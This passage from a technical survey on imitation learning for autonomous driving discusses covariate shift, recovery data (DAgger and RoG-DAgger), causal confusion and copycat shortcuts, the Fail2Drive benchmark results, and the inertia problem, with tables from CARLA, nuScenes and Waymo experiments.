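The effect of a policy's own errors is easiest to see when the other traffic stays as recorded. In *Rectify, Don't Regret*, Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) trained a model on nuScenes to predict the ego vehicle's path for six seconds. They then moved the vehicle along the model's predictions while all other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The vehicle left the road in 1.02% of cases when it followed a single plan for the full six seconds, 1.13% when the model replanned every two seconds, and 5.65% when the model replanned every half second.

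Replanning lets the model use newer information, but replanning too often increased collisions. The collision rate fell from 2.97% with a single plan to 2.49% with a plan every two seconds, then rose to 3.95% with a plan every half second. Each new plan started from a position that earlier plans had produced, and the model also took the vehicle's recent path as input, so its errors fed back into later plans.

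Yadav and colleagues then trained the same model partly on states it had drifted into, with the recorded path as the target. When the model replanned every half second, this training cut the rate of leaving the road by 67% and the collision rate by 22%. The other vehicles did not react in either condition, so the improvement came from better recovery from drift, not from better handling of changed traffic.

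In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a similar split in a complete driving system. They adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead, to follow routes. They tested it on 433 real scenes reconstructed in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator from NVIDIA, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded motion. They first trained the policy on human recordings. Then they let it drive, and a program with map access supplied paths from the states it reached back to the correct position.

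The table shows the number of scenes that scored zero at each stage. A lateral failure means the car left the road or its route, and a front collision means one in which the car was at fault.

| Stage | Lateral failures | Front collisions | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 132 | 38 | 77 | 247 |
| After training on human recordings | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| After training on its own states | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |

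Training on the policy's own states removed most of the remaining lateral failures but none of the front collisions. Front collisions occurred in 12 to 18 scenes under every training variation that Gao and colleagues tried.

The result shows that learning to return to the lane does not by itself teach a policy to react to other vehicles. This kind of training might still teach a policy to brake, but that was not tested here, because the program corrected only the path and never gave a target that slowed the car down, and a separate rule controlled the distance to the vehicle ahead.

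Timing connects the two sources of shift. Gao and colleagues knew when the human driver had passed the same place for 35 of the front collisions. The policy was ahead of the human in 31 of them, by a median of 2.0 seconds. A car that arrives at a junction two seconds early meets crossing traffic in positions that the human never faced, so the policy's own timing can create a conflict even when nobody has altered the traffic.

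### Recovery by steering toward the route

Many CARLA policies drift less than one might expect from cloning because they learn to steer towards the next target point. Target points are part of the policies' input and mark the centre of the lane along the planned route, about 30 metres apart on average. The policies learn this shortcut because the expert's path always passes through these points.

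To measure how much this helps, Jaeger and colleagues trained one version of TransFuser with the target points and another with only a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". On 16 routes in towns that were not in the training data, the version with target points completed 84% of the route on average, compared with 56% for the other. The version with target points never took a wrong turn or strayed more than 30 metres from its lane, while the version with commands did so 0.86 times per kilometre.

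Jaeger and colleagues also forced cars out of their lanes and examined the waypoints the policies then predicted. The waypoints led towards the nearest target point, although the training data contained no such situation. When that point was close, following the waypoints brought the car back to the lane centre, where the input resembled the training data again. Each target point therefore gave the policy a chance to correct its accumulated steering error before the error grew further.

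The same behaviour causes crashes when the next point is far away. If that point lies around a corner, a straight line to it cuts across the oncoming lane, and Jaeger and colleagues found two policies that planned such a path. They traced part of the problem to a layer in TransFuser that averages over the whole scene and so discards information about where things are. Replacing this layer cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding training images from shifted and rotated camera positions, with the targets corrected to match, cut them to 0.10.

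Target points help much less against adversarial traffic. A point marks the centre of the lane whether or not another vehicle is there. A policy that has swerved to avoid a car must still determine when it can safely return, and steering straight for the next point could take it back into that car's path. A high route completion score in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence that a policy can recover from an evasive manoeuvre.

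### Fixed manoeuvres and driving on after a crash

A policy may also learn the right manoeuvre only in the form that the expert used. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested this in PlanT 2.0 by editing its inputs to move the ego vehicle closer to a construction site blocking the lane. At a moderate distance, the planner produced a suitable lane change. At a shorter distance, it should have steered more sharply, but it planned a lane change of much the same shape, and the path ran into the obstacle.

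The failure probably occurs because the expert, PDM-Lite, makes nearly identical lane changes every time. A network can copy these accurately without learning how the angle should depend on the distance. Perception errors cannot be the cause, because PlanT 2.0 is privileged, meaning that it receives the true states of surrounding objects rather than sensor data.

Gerstenecker and colleagues had already applied the standard remedy for drift by adding training examples in which they slightly shifted and rotated the ego vehicle. These examples teach a planner to correct small deviations from the expert's path, but this planner still did not learn to plan a different path when the usual one no longer fits. Adversarial traffic can exploit this failure by making an obstacle appear later than usual.

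In closed-loop runs, the planner sometimes scraped the side of an obstacle, usually because it returned to its lane too early. PDM-Lite, the expert, also passes very close to obstacles but doesn't hit them. Since both use the same controller, Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the contact to the planner's predicted path. Demonstrations with very small safety margins are risky to copy because even a small error can cause a collision. Wider margins would make the same error harmless, but passing would be slower and less efficient.

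The data also lacks examples of what happens after a collision, because it contains only successful drives. In CARLA's scripted scenarios, Gerstenecker and colleagues saw numerous cases in which PlanT 2.0 kept accelerating after a crash, often into further collisions. They do not report the number of cases. Without examples of crashes, the planner apparently falls back on normal driving.

The benchmark's rules can reward driving on after a collision. Doing so may free the car and let it finish the route, which can raise its score despite the extra penalties, whereas if the car stays put, the run may end as blocked. On a real road, a driver who has just hit something should normally stop. Tests that end at the first impact, or that record only whether a collision happened, cannot detect this problem.

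### Adding demonstrations from dangerous states

If missing demonstrations cause these failures, adding them should help. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) tried this with SimLingo, a camera-based policy that learned from PDM-Lite. Of the 68 failed SimLingo routes analysed on Bench2Drive, 53 involved a collision, nearly always with another vehicle.

Zhong and colleagues then compared the time to collision in SimLingo's training data with that in its own driving on Bench2Drive. Values below two seconds were much more common in its own driving. The researchers regard this as a substantial covariate shift that leaves the policy little chance to learn to prevent or recover from a collision.

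The comparison supports their explanation but cannot prove it, because any policy that crashes more often than its expert will have more moments with a short time to collision, whatever causes the crashes. The gap also doesn't show how much each of the two sources of shift contributed. Bench2Drive's hazards are the same general kind as those in the training data, so much of the gap probably comes from how SimLingo drove.

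A stronger test is to add the missing data, but ordinary DAgger did this poorly. Zhong and colleagues let SimLingo drive on CARLA's training routes until it crashed, then asked what PDM-Lite would have done in the two seconds before each crash. When they simulated PDM-Lite's plans, about 30% still ended in a collision, rising to 43% for plans from the final second.

The expert, PDM-Lite, could not repair the mistake. It follows a fixed path and brakes fully when it predicts a collision, which is not enough when the car is already too close. It can also react to vehicles outside the camera's view, and the policy cannot copy those reactions.

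RoG-DAgger changes three things:

- The expert can steer as well as brake. If braking alone would not prevent the collision, it tries paths shifted sideways in steps of 20 centimetres, up to 3 metres, and keeps one only if a simulation of the next few seconds is free of collisions.
- In some runs the expert takes over before the crash, close to the last moment at which the simulation still finds a way out.
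- The expert plans only with road users that are within the policy's field of view.

Zhong and colleagues collected about 51,000 samples this way and continued SimLingo's training on a mix of new and old data. The table shows the results on Bench2Drive's scripted scenarios, with their own version of SimLingo as the starting point.

| Policy | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo before the added data | 86.59 | 66.36% |
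| Ordinary DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.85 | 66.66% |
| RoG-DAgger, only samples from after the takeover | 88.05 | 68.04% |
| RoG-DAgger, all samples | 90.34 | 73.51% |

Ordinary DAgger barely changed the success rate, while the full method raised it by about seven percentage points, or roughly 16 of the 220 routes. Most of that gain disappeared when Zhong and colleagues left out the samples from before the takeover, so examples of avoiding trouble apparently helped more than examples of recovering from it.

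Gerstenecker and colleagues list a standard deviation of 2.1 points for SimLingo's success rate, and the full gain is more than three times that. Removing any one of the three changes lowered the success rate by roughly 3.7 to 4.6 points. These drops differ by less than one point, which is too little to establish which change matters most.

The expert in RoG-DAgger drives worse than PDM-Lite, with a success rate of 81.81% against 92.27%, partly because it ignores vehicles that the policy cannot see, yet it produced the better student. For recovery data, having demonstrations that the policy can reproduce seems to matter more than having an expert that scores highly.

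The improvement was larger on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with routes about ten times as long, where the driving score doubled from 22 to 44. The new data may have reduced compounding error, which would help more on long routes. But the driving score multiplies the penalties for infractions, so even a constant reduction in infractions per kilometre would have a bigger effect on those routes.

Fail2Drive, a benchmark of scripted scenarios with unfamiliar objects and layouts, is a better test of states missing from the training data. Retraining raised the success rate on these scenarios from 55% to 66%. SimLingo often drove into a vehicle that blocked the whole road, whereas the retrained policy usually stopped, although its training routes contained no such scenario. The retrained policy succeeded in only 20% of the scenarios in which a wall blocked the road, and it did worse than SimLingo in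 a group of scenarios with harmless scene changes. Zhong and colleagues suspect that it had become too cautious around oddly placed construction objects and ran out of time.

Comparable data can come from real roads. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used 11,162 recordings from production vehicles in China in which a human had taken over from the driving system. They tested the retrained system in closed loop on reconstructions of other takeovers, where the surrounding traffic moved as it had in the recording. The success rate rose from 70.87% to 75.30% after retraining by imitation alone.

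A recording that starts four seconds before a takeover contains four seconds of the driving that the human then had to correct, so a policy that simply imitates it learns the late reaction together with the correction. Ren and colleagues therefore generated alternatives in which the human's correction began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, along with variations on the system's own plans. A second network, trained to rank such alternatives, replaced about a third of the targets in the six seconds before a takeover.

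This raised the success rate to 81.60%. The rate was about 75% when the only earlier correction available was the one shifted by half a second. Both the simulated and the real recovery data thus suggest that the seconds before a mistake becomes irreversible are the most valuable to demonstrate. However, the tests with real data used replayed traffic, so they do not show how the retrained system would handle a road user who keeps adapting to its evasive manoeuvres.

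## Causal confusion and other shortcuts

Extra demonstrations can teach a policy what to do in unfamiliar states, but they help much less if the policy bases its actions on the wrong part of the scene. In causal confusion, the policy relies on a correlate or effect of the expert's action.

### The brake-light example

The standard illustration is a thought experiment from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Network A gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, including a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only B can drive. Network A has learned to brake when the light is on. With no expert pressing the pedal, the light never comes on, so the network never brakes.

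The light predicts braking so well because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. When a pedestrian steps out, the expert brakes. A tenth of a second later, the expert is still braking because the pedestrian is still there, and the light is on because the expert was already braking. The previous situation and action together shape the current image, including both the pedestrian, which the expert responds to, and the light, which the expert ignores. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. It makes the light and the expert's current action agree on almost every frame, although the light has no effect on the action.

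With $a_t$ for the expert's action at time $t$ and $b_t$ for the brake light, the difference is

$$P(a_t=\text{brake}\mid b_t=\text{on})\approx 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad P(a_t=\text{brake}\mid do(b_t=\text{on}))=P(a_t=\text{brake})$$

The first expression describes the recordings. In the second, $do$ means that somebody switches the light on, whatever the car is doing. The expert then brakes no more often than usual. Behaviour cloning learns the first quantity, but on the road the policy needs the second, because its own actions now control the light. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can get the second quantity right only if it has identified the true causes of the expert's actions.

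The shortcut fails only once the policy is driving. Held-out recordings can't reveal the error, because they come from the same expert and the light is as reliable in them as in training.

### Better validation, worse driving

A telltale sign of causal confusion is therefore that an extra input lowers the error on held-out recordings but makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, they printed that action as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy that saw the number predicted held-out actions better than the policy that didn't, but played worse.

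For driving, "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reprints results that Dequan Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Wang's team trained two policies with the same architecture on overhead views, but gave only one of them the car's past positions.

| Input | Held-out perplexity (lower is better) | Distance (higher is better) | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
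| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with the history predicted the expert better than the policy without it, but covered only about half the distance. It also collided nearly twice as often on average, though collisions varied so widely that this difference alone is weak evidence.

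De Haan and colleagues call the results strong evidence of causal confusion. The results are also consistent with plain covariate shift, because a policy whose input includes its own past has more ways to encounter an unfamiliar input. Spencer and colleagues, as described earlier, prefer the covariate shift explanation. To separate the two, a tester has to change the suspect cue and nothing else.

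### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common form of causal confusion the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. The misleading cue is the previous action. They expect the problem when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out past actions from its input. Both conditions are normal in driving. Two consecutive camera images are enough to show roughly how fast the car is going and whether it is turning.

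A small example shows how attractive it is to copy the previous action. A 20-second recording at 10 frames a second, with two possible actions (drive and brake) and one 2-second braking event, has 200 frames. A policy could copy the previous action on 199 of them, and it would be wrong on only two, the one where the braking starts and the one where it ends. The table compares this policy with two others.

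| Policy | Wrong frames | Behaviour in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the previous action | 2 of 199 (1.0%) | Never brakes |
| Watches the road but reacts 0.3 s late | 6 of 199 (3.0%) | Brakes 0.3 s late |
| Always drives | 20 of 199 (10.1%) | Never brakes |

Training would pick the copycat, which has a third of the error of the policy that watches the road. In closed loop, though, the previous action is the policy's own. It starts by driving, so it copies "drive" on every frame and behaves exactly like the policy with the worst score. (If it starts with the brake on, it never sets off, which is the inertia problem.)

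Recorded driving is not much more varied than this. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) used 100 hours of CARLA driving for training. Steering and acceleration commands each run from −1 to 1, and the expert's combined command changed by less than about 0.03 in 68.8% of frames and by more than about 0.3 in only 9.0%.

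Trained networks tend to copy their past actions, though not perfectly. Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots by predicting each action from the nine before it. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.0011 for its clone's. The clone was more predictable than the expert for all six robots, and the clones with the largest gap tended to perform worst.

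An adversary's sudden move produces exactly the frames that a copycat gets wrong. To cause a collision, another road user has to make the ego vehicle's current motion unsafe. The correct action therefore changes at the moment of the cut-in or sudden braking, and the previous action no longer predicts it. In the example, such frames are 1% of the recording, so a policy can get all of them wrong with almost no increase in training loss. In an adversarial test, however, the outcome of nearly every run depends on them. A copycat might still happen to respond correctly if it is already braking when the attack begins.

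Copying past motion can't explain every crash under attack. KING's optimised adversaries caused AIM-BEV to crash even though its input covered only a single moment and so showed no past motion to copy.

### Tests that separate looking from copying

Chuang and colleagues tested for copying directly by editing the policy's inputs. The policy normally received the current image and the six before it. They picked moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep moving, then replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so the car seemed to be stationary. In 40.88% of cases the policy's output changed to stopping, even with no obstacle or red light ahead. The current image was the same in both conditions, so the change must have come from the past images. Frozen images also make other vehicles look stationary, which could account for some of the stops in traffic,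 but not for those on a clear road.

Another approach keeps the history and changes the destination. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) started from 3,888 scenarios in the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of real driving. For each, they searched the lane map for other places the car could have gone after the same first second, by turning, changing lane or going straight. This produced about 9,096 scenarios in which the same past can require different futures.

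The model tested was MTR, a motion-forecasting network that takes one second of history and outputs six candidate paths. The simulation was closed loop, and the other vehicles followed a simple car-following rule, so none was an adversary. The last column covers every run that ended before the vehicle reached the goal, collided or left the road.

| Goals | Policy | Reached goal | Collided | Left road | Other |
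|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | MTR, most probable path | 51.0% | 12.2% | 4.1% | 32.7% |
| Extended set | MTR, most probable path | 20.6% | 13.8% | 4.3% | 61.3% |
| Extended set | MTR, path nearest the goal | 30.8% | 15.6% | 8.9% | 44.7% |
| Extended set | Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 49.6% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 1.3% |

The fall from 51.0% to 20.6% means little, because MTR's most probable path doesn't depend on the goal. If the extended set contains all the original goals, as its description suggests, success on those alone would give a rate of about 21.8%, so this version reached almost none of the new goals.

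The third row is a fairer test because the simulator always followed whichever of the six paths ended nearest the goal. The car still reached the goal in only 30.8% of scenarios, so MTR's proposals apparently often fail to include the required manoeuvre. Copying is one possible reason, but some of the new goals also call for rarer manoeuvres than the originals. Zhou and colleagues don't report how this version did on the original goals, so the size of the drop is unknown. Collisions rose only a little, which suggests that in cooperative traffic a policy that extrapolates its past usually misses its goal without crashing.

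Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, went further and removed all view of current traffic. They replaced the camera input of DrivoR, a recent end-to-end planner, with stored features from earlier drives past the same spot, which could still show the road layout. The planner also received the car's speed and a navigation command, and on real-world data the car's acceleration too.

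| Test | With cameras | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, one four-second plan | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine, closed loop with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 |

On NAVSIM, the blinded planner came within three points of the original. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which it had correctly stopped for a red light or a crosswalk, and found that in most of them the car was already braking when the test began. The human driver had already reacted, so the planner only had to keep braking. A camera-based planner that drove this way would lose few points on NAVSIM, though this result doesn't show that such planners do.

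The gap was much wider in RealEngine, a photorealistic simulator, particularly in the safety tests, which inserted extra road users. There were only 21 of these tests, so the exact scores are uncertain. Every Bench2Drive scenario starts from a standstill, so the initial speed provides no information.

### Remedies for copying

Withholding the history is the obvious remedy, but a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Chuang and colleagues compared the alternatives in closed loop on NoCrash, a CARLA benchmark of 25 routes in four kinds of weather, with ordinary traffic and no optimised adversaries. They withheld the car's speed from every policy. The table gives the number of successes out of 100 in the training town.

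| Method | What it changes | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | No history at all | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Plain history | Nothing | 67.1 | 34.1 |
| History dropout | Blanks past images at random during training | 70.1 | 35.6 |
| Adversarial features | Strips the previous action from the network's internal features | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe weighting | Gives more weight to frames where the action changes | 74.4 | 41.9 |
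| DAgger | Adds 150,000 expert labels on the policy's own states | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Residual prediction | Trains the history features to predict the change in action | 78.1 | 52.0 |

History helped here, unlike in Grand Theft Auto, because without it the policy had no information about speed. But it also introduced the copycat problem. In many of the plain-history policy's failures, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted.

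In Wen and colleagues' adversarial method, a second network learns to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't push the policy to erase information it needs to predict that action. The method worked well on simulated robots with simple numerical inputs, raising the hopping robot's average reward from 293 to 1,086. On camera images it did no better than plain history, and Wen and colleagues had already reported little improvement with images.

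Residual prediction splits the network into two parts. The first takes the history as input and learns to predict only $a_t-a_{t-1}$, the change in the expert's action. Because the previous action is subtracted from the target, training does little to make the first part store it. The second part combines the first part's features with the current image to choose the action, and its training signal is blocked from changing the history features. In the frozen-history test, residual prediction reduced the share of moving cars that stopped from 40.88% to 16.18%.

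Much of the gain may come from splitting the network rather than from what the history part learns. When Chuang and colleagues instead trained the history part to predict the previous action, which was the information they wanted to remove, the policy still managed 47.0 successes in dense traffic, compared with 52.0 for the full method and 34.1 for plain history.

To remedy causal confusion, De Haan and colleagues train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, run it in the environment with different subsets, and keep the subset that earns the most reward. A few tens of episodes were enough on simple control tasks. They did not test the method on driving, and it requires inputs that separate cleanly into causes and distractions, which raw camera images don't provide.

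As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes. This raised the share of goals reached from 30.8% to 49.6%, but the car also left the road three times as often and had more collisions, so it is hard to call this policy safer.

Removing a single cue may just lead the policy to rely on another. When the drone policy in *Aero-VPA* (2026) no longer received the last velocity command, it used the measured velocity as a shortcut instead. Newer planners also still rely on shortcuts. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that the widely used Diffusion Planner loses nearly 10 percentage points in closed loop when it receives additional data on the ego vehicle's state.

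### Mistaking the car's angle for a clear road

PlanT 2.0 takes as input a snapshot of the objects around the car, but not the car's own speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues left the speed out because including it made the driving worse in early experiments, which they attributed to causal confusion. But the car's angle on the road also contains information about what it has just been doing.

They tested this by editing scenes in which an obstacle blocked the lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to go around. With the car pointing straight ahead, the planner correctly predicted a low speed. They then rotated the car by hand and changed nothing else. In all four scenarios, the predicted speed jumped to that of normal driving at around 10 to 15 degrees of rotation.

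This failure comes from the demonstrations, which contain only successful manoeuvres. The expert, PDM-Lite, starts to turn out only when the road is free, so a car at an angle beside an obstacle always has a clear road ahead in the training data. As with the brake light, the policy has learned to use an effect of the expert's decision as a cue to act. The shifted and rotated training examples described earlier reduced the problem but didn't remove it at larger angles.

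This weakness looks easy to attack. An oncoming car could speed up once the ego vehicle has begun to pull out, and the planner might still complete the overtaking manoeuvre. However, the test did not execute the plans, so it gives no crash rate, and the oncoming traffic came from an ordinary CARLA scenario, not an adversarial one.

### Changing one factor at a time

The edited scenes in PlanT 2.0 showed what one privileged planner intended to do. The same researchers then built a closed-loop benchmark, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), to find out whether camera-based policies have similar flaws and crash because of them. It contains 200 short CARLA routes in 100 pairs. The two routes in a pair have the same location, traffic and starting points. One has a standard CARLA scenario or no hazard, and the other has a scripted change, such as an unfamiliar object in place of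 a parked car.

The changes come in 17 classes, which fall into four categories:

- **Behaviour:** the car must do something that the training data rarely shows, such as wait at a completely blocked road.
- **Lateral:** the car must steer around an obstacle with an unfamiliar look or layout.
- **Longitudinal:** the car must brake for an unfamiliar reason, such as an animal.
- **Robustness:** the change is irrelevant, and the car should drive on as normal.

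Across seven learned policies, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. An extended version of the rule-based expert fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so a driver with perfect information could complete nearly all the altered routes.

The table shows the four policies that drove reliably on the standard routes. HiP-AD uses six cameras, SimLingo uses one camera and a language model, and TransFuser++ uses a camera and lidar. The last four columns show the relative change in the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate.

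| Policy | Success, standard | Success, altered | Behaviour | Lateral | Longitudinal | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −46.6% | −27.1% | −5.6% | +4.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −64.2% | −32.2% | −9.0% | −5.9% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −43.9% | −30.6% | −7.8% | −2.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −59.7% | −44.4% | −6.2% | −13.7% |

PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on the standard routes but also the largest relative drop, even though it never has to recognise anything in an image. Better perception alone would therefore not eliminate the drop.

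The harmonic mean is $2DS/(D+S)$ for a driving score $D$ and success rate $S$, so it is zero whenever no run succeeds, even if the car covered most of the route. Many scenario classes also have only about six pairs. A fall from 100 to 0 in one class is good evidence of a specific flaw, but it doesn't reliably show how often that flaw would matter.

#### Blocked roads

In one class of scenarios, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the car has to wait 60 seconds for them to disappear. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one example, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

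When a large wall blocked the road, the scores of all four policies fell from around 100 to 0. Most of the walls carried a life-size photograph of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. TransFuser++ also drove into the walls, even though its lidar can detect a wall regardless of the picture on it.

These large drops are weaker evidence of shortcuts than they look. The paired route for a blocked road has no hazard, so the comparison does not separate the new task's difficulty from its novelty. The training data contains only obstacles that a car can pass, so the policies were never trained to wait at one. That gap could explain the failure even if no cue misled the policies. The same applies to the scenarios in which pedestrians walk along the lane.

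Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, varied the hazard in finer steps by narrowing the gap between two cars parked on either side of a CARLA road until the ego vehicle could no longer fit through. They ran each policy three times at each of the four widths they classed as blocked. TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs, while SimLingo stopped in none and hit the cars every time. TransFuser++ can evidently stop for a road blocked by ordinary parked cars, so its failures in Fail2Drive seem to depend on what blocks the road and how.

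The driving score can reward a car for continuing after a collision, and it did so here. SimLingo averaged 52.2 on the blocked widths, while TransFuser++ averaged 40.6. The success rate avoids this problem.

#### Unfamiliar obstacles and altered construction sites

The clearest evidence of shortcuts is in the lateral category, where both routes in a pair contain an obstacle and the correct response is similar. When Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced the usual parked car or construction site with other objects, the harmonic mean fell to 22.8 for TransFuser++ and to between 11 and 12 for the other three policies. The objects were large and plainly visible. In one case, the obstacle showed up clearly in the lidar data, but TransFuser++ predicted no object there. Many of the new objects come from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so an unfamiliar visual style is unlikely to be the main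 reason for the drop.

Altered construction sites show which cues the policies had learned:

| Policy | What changed | Harmonic mean before | Harmonic mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | Main warning sign removed | 33.15 | 0.00 |
| SimLingo | Main warning sign removed | 75.74 | 56.12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Cones removed, warning sign left | 100.00 | 0.00 |

TransFuser++ depended on the sign and PlanT 2.0 on the cones, although both had learned from the same type of construction site. The sign and the cones always appear together in training, so either cue is enough there. Gerstenecker and colleagues suspect that TransFuser++ had memorised what the standard site looks like in lidar, since SimLingo, which has no lidar, did much better. Edited inputs had already suggested that PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones, and the closed-loop result confirms it.

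The cue can also trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre. PlanT 2.0 swerved for a construction site beside its lane and for a single mailbox on the centre line. Its training data included static objects only from construction sites, so it had no examples of static objects that it could ignore. An adversary might exploit this by placing a harmless object where a swerve would lead into oncoming traffic, though Fail2Drive's scripts do not include this case.

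The four policies lost only 7.2% on average from changes in the longitudinal category, and three of them still obeyed stop signs partly covered by snow or stickers. Some policies still relied on narrow cues in this category. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0, for example, collided more often when an ordinary car, rather than an emergency vehicle, took their right of way.

### How far CARLA's repetition is to blame

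Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of these failures to repetition in CARLA. The simulator reuses a small set of objects in fixed arrangements, and the expert responds to them nearly the same way each time. This repetition also affects perception. CARLA's standard scenario always parks the obstructing car in the same position, and when the researchers turned it, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often still predicted the usual orientation.

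Overlap between training and test data seems to matter less for places than for scenarios, although the evidence conflicts. PlanT 2.0's score on CARLA's long validation routes fell from 28.6 to 13.4 when it was trained without data from the town where those routes lie. That town had supplied almost 40% of the data, so the new training set was also less varied. When Löwens and colleagues removed two towns from DrivoR's Bench2Drive training data and tested it only in those towns, its driving score barely changed, from 61.0 to 61.2. Bench2Drive's training data comes from 12 towns, so DrivoR probably still met the same types of scenario in the others.

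The expert's behavior in the training data evidently matters as well as the variety of objects in it. The near-crash demonstrations that Zhong and colleagues added to SimLingo's training also helped on Fail2Drive's altered routes, although they came from CARLA's ordinary training routes.

Explicit geometry also helps. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds programmed skills to an unchanged driving model, AutoMoT. One of these skills plans a path around an obstacle from its measured size and the free road beside it. Adding the skills raised the success rate on Bench2Drive from 75.45% to 92.73%, and also raised it on Fail2Drive. The researchers had revised the skills using results from both benchmarks, so the gain on truly unfamiliar obstacles is probably smaller.

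Copying should persist in any driving data, because real drivers also change their actions slowly, and the results from NAVSIM and Diffusion Planner both involve real recordings. A rule such as "cones mean change lane" should be harder to learn from real roads, where construction sites vary and many cones stand beside lanes that remain open. No one has yet checked this with a paired test like Fail2Drive on policies trained on real driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied data, and their toolbox can generate it, but even in CARLA they have not reported the direct experiment of retraining the same policy on varied construction sites to see whether the shortcut disappears.

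## Inertia: staying stopped after a stop

When a driving policy copies its past motion, the effect is especially visible after a stop. The car stays where it is even after the reason for stopping has gone. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) called this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* and attributed it to how much of the recorded driving is spent waiting.

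### Why zero speed becomes a cue to stay

Suppose an expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has 10 frames a second. That gives 300 stationary frames. One frame later, the car is still stationary in 299 cases and has started to move in only one, so

$$P(\text{stationary next}\mid\text{stationary now})=\frac{299}{300}\approx 99.7\%$$

A policy that applies no throttle whenever its speed is zero gets 299 of the 300 frames right without using the light. On the road, its one mistake leaves the car stopped permanently, because the speed stays at zero without throttle and the policy therefore never applies any.

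Changing the loss function doesn't help. If speed were the only cue, training on absolute error would push the throttle at standstill towards the median of the 300 recorded values, which is zero. Training on squared error would push it towards the mean, which is 1/300 of the throttle the expert used to pull away and too little to move a car. A policy that recognised the green light could also get the last frame right, but this improves its prediction on only one frame in 300, and a small light in the rain is much harder to learn from than a speed reading.

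More data of the same kind doesn't help either. Codevilla's team trained a camera policy that also receives the car's current speed and a navigation command, using 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of CARLA driving. They tested it in closed loop on the NoCrash benchmark, without adversaries. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car stood still without throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures grew with the amount of training data, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. Additional driving data also includes more waiting, so the cue stays as reliable as before.

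Which failures a policy develops evidently also depends partly on chance, not only on the recordings it learns from. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies that differed only in the random seed used for training. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other ran out of time more often and tended to stop where there was no danger.

### The traffic that triggers it

Inertia can occur after any road user forces a stop and then leaves, for example when a van cuts in and turns off at the next junction, or when a pedestrian finishes crossing. The policy is right to stop, but it stays stopped after the conflict is over, so the failure usually doesn't cause a crash. In CARLA, the run may instead end with a "vehicle blocked" infraction, which, as Gerstenecker and colleagues note, can terminate the whole route.

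The danger is mainly to the traffic behind, because a following driver who sees a clear road expects the car ahead to move off. Gao and colleagues describe how, in AlpaSim's replayed traffic, a car that stops on time but sets off late gets hit by the vehicle following it. A human driver would usually brake, so replayed traffic exaggerates the risk. A test that counts only the collisions the ego vehicle causes would miss this problem.

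The results for openpilot on HUGSIM show how stalling can inflate a safety score. The unmodified model completed only 21.7% of the route on average, yet it had the best no-collision score of the seven systems that Gao and colleagues compared, at 0.819. After their additional training, it completed 53.5% of the route and its no-collision score fell to 0.771. (The unmodified model has no input for a route, so inertia may not be the reason it stalled.)

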